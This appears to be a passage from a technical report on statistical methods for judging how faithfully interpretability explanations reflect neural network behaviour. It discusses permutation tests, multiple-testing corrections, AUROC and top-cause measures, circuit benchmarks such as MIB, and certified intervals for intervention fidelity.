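A permutation test is valid only if each shuffled version goes through every step the real data went through. A researcher who tries several cutoffs and reports the highest score has to try the same cutoffs on every shuffle.

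For the six components, a cutoff of 0.25 on the effects gives the highest rho, 0.77. At that cutoff, all five assignments with the largest claim on component 1 score 0.77, so p = 5/30 = 0.17. If we also choose the best cutoff for each assignment, a sixth reaches 0.77 and p = 6/30 = 0.20. Choosing the cutoff raises the score from 0.72 to 0.77 but doubles the p-value from 0.10 to 0.20.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, repeat a much longer selection. They look for attention heads that make the small language model Pythia-410M change its preference between two words when the counts of two symbols in the prompt change. They shortlist 192 of 384 heads, reduce these to 48 by intervening on each head, and then add heads one at a time to build a set of at most 12. The selected sets account for 65.5% to 91.6% of the change, while random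 sets with the same number of heads in each layer account for 2% to 7%.

That comparison is not quite fair, because only the selected heads came out of a search. The researchers also built a null distribution that includes the search. Each matched pair of prompts has one with a high count and one with a low count. In each of 99 trials, they swapped the two labels of each pair with probability one half and reran the whole selection. The statistic combines how much of the change disappears when they remove the heads with how closely patching the heads recreates it. It was 2.69 on the real data (95% interval 2.55 to 2.80), and no trial reached that value. The p-value is (0 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.01, the smallest that 99 trials allow.

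Li and colleagues could run the test for only one of their four ways of ordering the symbols. In the other three, each count has just one possible prompt, so repeated runs add no independent pairs to swap. They report these three as untestable. They also say the significant result does not show that the selected heads are the only ones responsible.

### Eighty tests of twenty features

For the linear probe, each of Xie and Al-Moubayed's ten random draws of 20 features had eight tests, because four attribution methods were each scored on size and on direction. None of the 80 results was significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at the 0.05 level.

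The procedure makes this outcome likely even if some of the relations are real. For a single result among 80 tests to be significant, its p-value must be at most 0.05/80 = 0.0006, which requires a correlation of about ±0.70 with 20 features. The strongest relation in the ten draws was between the direction of the probe's weights and the direction of the effects. Its correlation averaged 0.32 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so only about one draw in fifty would reach 0.70. If ten tests had small p-values together, the required correlation would fall to about 0.59, still far above the average of 0.32.

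Over the full pool of 116 features, the same relation has a correlation of 0.36 and an adjusted p-value of 0.0007. The draws of 20 were too small to detect it after the correction.

The 80 tests also include duplicates. Xie and Al-Moubayed prove, and check numerically, that three of the four methods (SHAP, integrated gradients, and gradient times input) are the same formula for a linear probe. Each draw therefore has four distinct tests, not eight, and the ten draws have 40. Counting the duplicates makes the correction too lenient for these three methods and too strict for the probe's weights. A strong result for SHAP appears three times, so it needs a correlation of only about 0.65 to pass, while one for the probe's weights needs 0.70. If each test were counted once, both would need about 0.67.

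In the full pool, the duplicates turn two significant results out of four into "4/8". SHAP's adjusted p-value for size is 0.011 under either count, because the procedure depends on the share of small p-values, which doesn't change. But a reader could take 4/8 to mean that three methods had passed independently.

Permutation can also correct for testing several explanations. The analyst shuffles the effects instead of the claims, so that each shuffle applies to every explanation of the same causes, and records the highest score that any explanation gets in each shuffle. An explanation's adjusted p-value is the share of shuffles in which this highest score is at least as high as the explanation's own score. Adding a copy of an explanation doesn't change any adjusted p-value, because identical explanations get identical scores. The method treats explanations reasonably evenly when the score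 is r or rho, because every explanation's scores have the same variance, 1/(n − 1), under the null hypothesis.

Correcting for multiple tests cannot make up for having too few causes. With two tests, Holm's method requires the smaller p-value to be at most 0.025. The smallest possible p-value is 0.033 for the six components and 0.042 for four causes without ties, so neither can meet that requirement.

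## Measures to use instead of a correlation

A correlation depends on whether an explanation names the right causes, whether it orders them correctly and how far apart it places them. Researchers usually want to make a narrower claim, and most such claims can be tested directly with a different measure. The table applies these measures to the six components, for which the correlation is r = 0.85.

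| Claim | Measure | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation names the main cause | Top-cause hit | Hit | 1/6 by chance |
| It separates causes from non-causes | Precision and recall | 1 and 0.67 | |
| | AUROC | 0.83 | 0.50 by chance |
| Its sizes are right | Mean absolute error | 0.147 | 0.120 for claiming nothing |
| Its components are enough | Intervention on the whole set | Needs a new experiment | Random sets of the same size |

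### Naming the main cause

An explanation scores a hit if the cause it rates highest also has the largest measured effect. Component 1 has both the highest rating and the largest effect, so the explanation scores a hit. Random placement would produce a hit one time in six, the same chance as for the high r.

The hit rate over many examples is more informative. With 30 questions of five causes each, guessing produces six hits on average, and eleven or more only 2.6% of the time. If the number of causes, n, varies between examples, the chance rate is the average of 1/n. When t causes tie for the highest claim and one of them has the largest effect, counting the example as 1/t of a hit keeps its chance rate at 1/n.

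The measure works only when one effect is clearly the largest. In both measurements of the six components, component 1's effect was larger than any other by at least 0.25, many times the standard error of 0.015. In the question about the wheelchair user and the jogger, the three effects were too close together for fifty answers per version to show which was largest. The analyst should exclude such examples, using a rule fixed before looking at the claims.

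A hit does not show that the explanation missed component 2. The hit rate also counts a near miss the same as any other miss. An explanation that always swaps the top two of five causes has a rho of 0.90 but a hit rate of zero.

### Separating causes from non-causes

Precision is the share of the named causes that are real, and recall is the share of the real causes that the explanation names. Suppose a component counts as a real cause if its effect is nonzero, and only components 1, 2 and 3 have nonzero effects. An explanation that names only components 1 and 3 then has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3.

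Precision and recall both depend on the labels. With the noise-based cutoff of 0.021 from the section on cutoffs, only components 1 and 2 count as real. Component 3 becomes a false alarm, and both measures are 0.50.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen real cause has a higher claim than a randomly chosen non-cause, with ties counting half. It needs labels but no threshold on the claims. If components 1, 2 and 3 are real causes, there are nine pairs of a real cause and a non-cause. Components 1 and 3 each have higher claims than all three non-causes, and component 2 ties with all three, so AUROC is 7.5/9 = 0.83. If only components 1 and 2 are real causes, it is 5.5/8 = 0.69.

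Joint zeros, which are components with no claim and no effect, affect these measures less than they affect a correlation. Adding twenty of them leaves precision, recall and the AUROC of 0.83 unchanged. But with few causes, a high AUROC can still arise by chance. Six of the 30 possible assignments of the claims give an AUROC of at least 0.83, so the permutation p-value is 0.20.

### Getting the sizes right

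Mean absolute error requires claims in the same units as the effects. Suppose the explanation's numbers predict the drop in logit difference. The errors for components 1, 2 and 3 are then 0.40, 0.20 and 0.28, and the other three are zero, for a mean of 0.88/6 = 0.147. Predicting zero for every component would give a smaller error, 0.72/6 = 0.120, so an explanation with an r of 0.85 can still predict the effects less accurately than this baseline.

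If the claims have no units, the analyst can multiply them all by one constant. A factor of 5/9 makes component 1 exact and lowers the mean error to 0.058. Component 2 then has the largest error. The factor should come from other examples, because fitting it to the same six effects understates the error.

Including causes whose predicted and measured effects are both zero lowers the mean absolute error. Adding twenty of them reduces it from 0.147 to 0.034. Dividing the total error by the total error of an all-zero prediction avoids this problem, because the ratio is 0.88/0.72 = 1.22 with or without them. Measurement noise also limits how low the error can go. At a standard error of 0.015, even a perfect explanation would have a mean absolute error of about 0.012.

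Measuring error in the same units as the effects is most useful when all the effects are small. Toker and colleagues found that demographic concepts affect proprietary language models much less than they affect other models. For such a model, a score based on the order of the effects may mostly reflect noise, while an error score would correctly favor an explanation that assigns these concepts almost no influence.

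### Intervening on the whole set

Testing whether a few components are enough to produce a behavior requires intervening on them together. The effect of a set often differs from the sum of its components' effects, as with the two interacting steps in Shah's artificial agent. If the effects were additive, components 1 and 3 would account for 0.52 of the total of 0.72, or 72%, and components 1 and 2 for 97%.

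Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compare methods for finding circuits. They keep a circuit C intact, replace all other activity with activity from an altered prompt, and compute

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is a logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. A circuit that recovers nothing has f = 0, and one that matches the full model has f = 1. Some circuits exceed 1 because they leave out components that work against the answer.

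To avoid choosing one circuit size, the benchmark measures f at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections, and computes two areas:

- CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of f against size. Higher is better, so it rewards circuits that perform the task well.
- CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between that curve and the line f = 1. Zero is best, so it rewards circuits that behave like the model, including its mistakes.

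These areas give most of their weight to large circuits. Half of the horizontal axis covers circuits with more than half of the connections, while circuits small enough for a person to study take up about a hundredth of it. This weighting also explains why random circuits in the benchmark have a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75, since circuits that recover nothing at any size up to 50% have a CMD of 0.75. A method whose circuits recover nothing at 5% of the connections and everything from 10% upward would get an excellent CMD of 0.07.

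Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to contain a known circuit, which provides the true labels needed to compute AUROC. The best method scored 0.81 and random scores got 0.44. Measuring the exact effect of each connection separately scored 0.28, although the same approach had the best CMD, 0.02, on one task in GPT-2. The researchers suggest that they used too few examples for this slow method, and that effects measured one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many connections together. The second explanation also matters for faithfulness correlations, which treat single effects as the truth, because a high correlation with single effects is not evidence that the top-ranked components suffice.

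*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on this benchmark in which three teams submitted eight circuit-finding methods. One team resampled the training data, dropped connections whose estimated effect changed sign between resamples, and improved how it selected the rest. Its CMD scores were among the best on most tasks it entered, but on one multiple-choice task it did worse than a standard method, scoring 0.45 against 0.09. An ensemble that averages the scores of four methods did best on CPR.

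Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner, because the ranking depends on the metric. Many of the leading CMD scores differ by only 0.01 or 0.02 and are reported without intervals, and the multiple-choice test has just 50 private questions. The submissions also lack results for many combinations of model and task.

The two areas, CMD and CPR, may be computed from different circuits. For any one series of circuits, CMD is at least the distance between CPR and 1. On the name-completion task in GPT-2, the ensemble has a CMD of 0.03 and a CPR of 2.43, so the two scores must come from different circuits, presumably ones selected for each goal.

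### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A circuit's score means little without a reference point. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, propose three strict tests:

1. Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other. The test allows a deviation of 0.1 from one half.
2. Independence: after the researcher removes the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's. A permutation test checks this.
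3. Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of irrelevant connections, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove connections from those.

Two circuits built into artificial networks passed all three tests. Of four circuits discovered in trained models, one passed independence and minimality, one passed only minimality, and the two from GPT-2 passed none. Removing about 20% of the connections from GPT-2's name-completion circuit, or about 50% from its circuit for comparing years, caused little loss of faithfulness.

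A circuit passes the equivalence test when the test finds no significant difference, and the independence test when it finds no significant relation. A bad circuit can therefore pass if the study has too little data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens.

Two other tests are more flexible and compare the circuit with random ones. In the sufficiency test, the researchers draw 100 random circuits and test whether the candidate circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of all such circuits. To pass at the 5% level, it must be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than even random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, which is strong evidence that they are not arbitrary.

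The other test removes the circuit and compares the damage with that from removing random circuits. Removing either of the same two GPT-2 circuits did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened when the researchers substituted activity from a similar prompt, but not when they set activity to zero. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

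Comparison with random sets is now common, but it is more useful when the random sets are harder to beat. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism (2026)* compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets that have the same number of connections. Every circuit beats all of its random sets, so the comparison cannot distinguish good circuits from mediocre ones.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning (2026)* uses a stricter design. It selects attention heads on one batch of prompts and tests them on a fresh batch, against random sets with the same number of heads in the same layers. This control exposed a failure in one test, where the selected heads did no better than a random set or no heads at all. A final set of 189 heads raised the output margin on one type of label to 0.89, compared with 0.55 for the intact model and −0.64 for a random set. Outperforming the model would improve a circuit's CPR score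 but worsen its CMD score.

Anani and colleagues addressed unnecessary connections. Their certified circuits matched the best accuracy of a standard search method on three language tasks while using 38% to 75% fewer connections.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

A researcher who checks a score as the data come in, and stops when it looks good, can make an ordinary confidence interval invalid. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes intervals that remain valid under such checking. The method has three steps:

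1. State which inputs and which interventions the claim covers, and with what probabilities.
2. Define a score Y between 0 and 1 for a single intervention on a single input.
3. Draw inputs and interventions from the stated distributions, and estimate the mean of Y with an interval.

The simplest interval uses Hoeffding's bound, which holds for any quantity between 0 and 1. For a half-width ε at confidence 1 − δ, it requires

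n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where n is now the number of interventions. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is 3.689/0.005, or 738 interventions after rounding up. The researcher has to fix that number in advance.

A confidence sequence gives an interval after each observation, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true mean. In Asiaee's simplest version, the interval after n observations has an error allowance of δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²), and the allowances sum to δ, the total error probability of 5%. A half-width of 0.05 then takes about 4,200 interventions, nearly six times as many as with a fixed sample size.

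A second version needs far fewer observations when the scores vary little. In this version, a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against a candidate value c for the mean. Each observation Y multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(Y − c), where the gambler chooses λ using only earlier observations. If c is the true mean, the game is fair, and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The 95% interval contains every value of c for which the capital has not reached 20.

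Asiaee tested circuits of different sizes for the name-completion task in GPT-2. The score is the share of the lost logit difference restored by copying the circuit's activity from a normal prompt into a corrupted one. Scores outside the range 0 to 1 are set to the nearest limit.

| Heads in the circuit | Mean recovery | Samples to certify 0.90, Hoeffding | Samples to certify 0.90, betting | Samples to certify 0.95, betting |
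|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | Over 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | Over 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

After 2,000 samples, the interval's half-width is about 0.070 with Hoeffding's bound and 0.005 with the betting method. All five circuits clearly recover most of the behavior, and adding ten heads to the smallest circuit raises its score by less than 0.01. Asiaee recommends comparing two circuits on the same samples and computing an interval for the difference in their scores. The results don't include random sets of heads, so they don't show how much of the recovery is specific to these circuits.

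In a separate check with 500 runs per setting, the researcher examined the intervals after every ten samples. The nominal 90% betting sequence contained the true value in 93% of runs, and the Hoeffding sequence contained it in every run.

The certificate covers only the stated interventions. In an experiment with a digit classifier, one compressed version of the network had a fidelity of 0.984 when each unit had a 10% chance of having its activity swapped, and 0.559 when the chance was 50%. Both values can be precise, but their intervals don't show which swap probability is relevant to the researcher's question. Limiting the score to the range 0 to 1 also hides overshooting, which CMD would count as an error.

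The approach also works for some measures suited to small cause sets, such as the top-cause hit rate. Each example scores 0 or 1, so 738 independent examples would be enough to estimate the rate to within 0.05.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends certification to claims about circuits selected by a search, such as "at most three heads suffice". A set of heads suffices if copying its activity from another prompt switches the model to that prompt's answer more often than a threshold, for example 90% of the time.

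When many sets are compared, the highest estimate is likely to be too high. Using the usual approach of estimating each set's success on 100 prompts, He and colleagues found that claims false by half a percentage point passed 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, 16% still passed. In 3,600 runs of their own test on the same kind of claim, none passed.

The number of interventions needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the best set's success rate and the threshold. For a threshold of 90% and an error rate of 5%, their lower bound is about 180 interventions if the best set succeeds 95% of the time, but 5,200 if it succeeds 91% of the time. They certified 220 of 223 claims in models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. Showing that no smaller set suffices takes more interventions, because the test has to rule out every smaller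 set. Testing all pairs of heads in a model took 100,000 to 300,000.

### Testing the measures themselves

A useful measure should at least rate a real explanation as more faithful than random numbers. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) defines diagnosticity as how often a measure does this. The study paired explanations from standard methods with random scores for the same text and tested six metrics on two classifiers, BERT and a smaller convolutional network (CNN).

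| Metric | BERT | CNN | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability lost by removing the top tokens | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Probability kept with only the top tokens | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Correlation with probability as tokens are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation with the effect of removing each token | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of tokens to remove before the answer flips | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
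| Whether removing the top token flips the answer | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The fourth metric is a faithfulness correlation. It did only moderately worse than the best metrics, and Chan and colleagues object to the two correlations mainly because they take more computation. But the comparison probably overstates how well it performs. One of the six explanation settings scores each token by the probability lost when that token is removed. By the paper's formula, the metric measures a token's effect the same way, so the correlation in that setting is always 1. If each setting supplied a sixth of the pairs, the win rate on the rest was only about 60% for BERT and 65% for the CNN, where guessing would give 50%. The texts averaged 20 to 193 tokens, so these results came from larger cause sets than most in this report.

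Removing one token rarely flips an answer, so a random explanation usually gets the same score as the one it is compared with. Ties count as failures, which is why the scores in the last row are low even though the metric doesn't usually prefer random explanations. A top-cause measure should therefore compare effect sizes instead of recording whether the answer changed.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, test metrics for written explanations. Random text would be too easy to reject, so they edit a model's knowledge in two ways that lead to the same answer for different reasons. For instance, both edited models answer that Rihanna is not a singer, one because its edit made her a researcher and the other because its edit made her a lawyer. An explanation that gives either reason is faithful to one model and unfaithful to the other.

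In the preprint, results varied widely by task and model. A metric that replaces the model's written reasoning with dots scored the faithful explanation higher in 82% of cases on one task-model pair and 27% on another. Metrics based on changes in probability did much better than those that record only whether the answer changed, largely because the latter produce many ties. The benchmark also depends on the edits working. On the analogy task, the edited models assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation less than half the time, so low scores there may not reflect a weakness in the metrics.

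### When a correlation is still the right choice

A correlation requires neither a common scale nor labels, and it gives partial credit to an explanation that consistently ranks the most important cause second. It also requires only the single-cause effects that a study may already have, while a test of sufficiency requires new interventions.

These advantages are greatest when a researcher compares how well two methods order causes across many examples, since the average can be precise even if each example has few causes. For a single example, a small table of claims and effects is often more useful than any score, because a reader can immediately see which causes the explanation missed.
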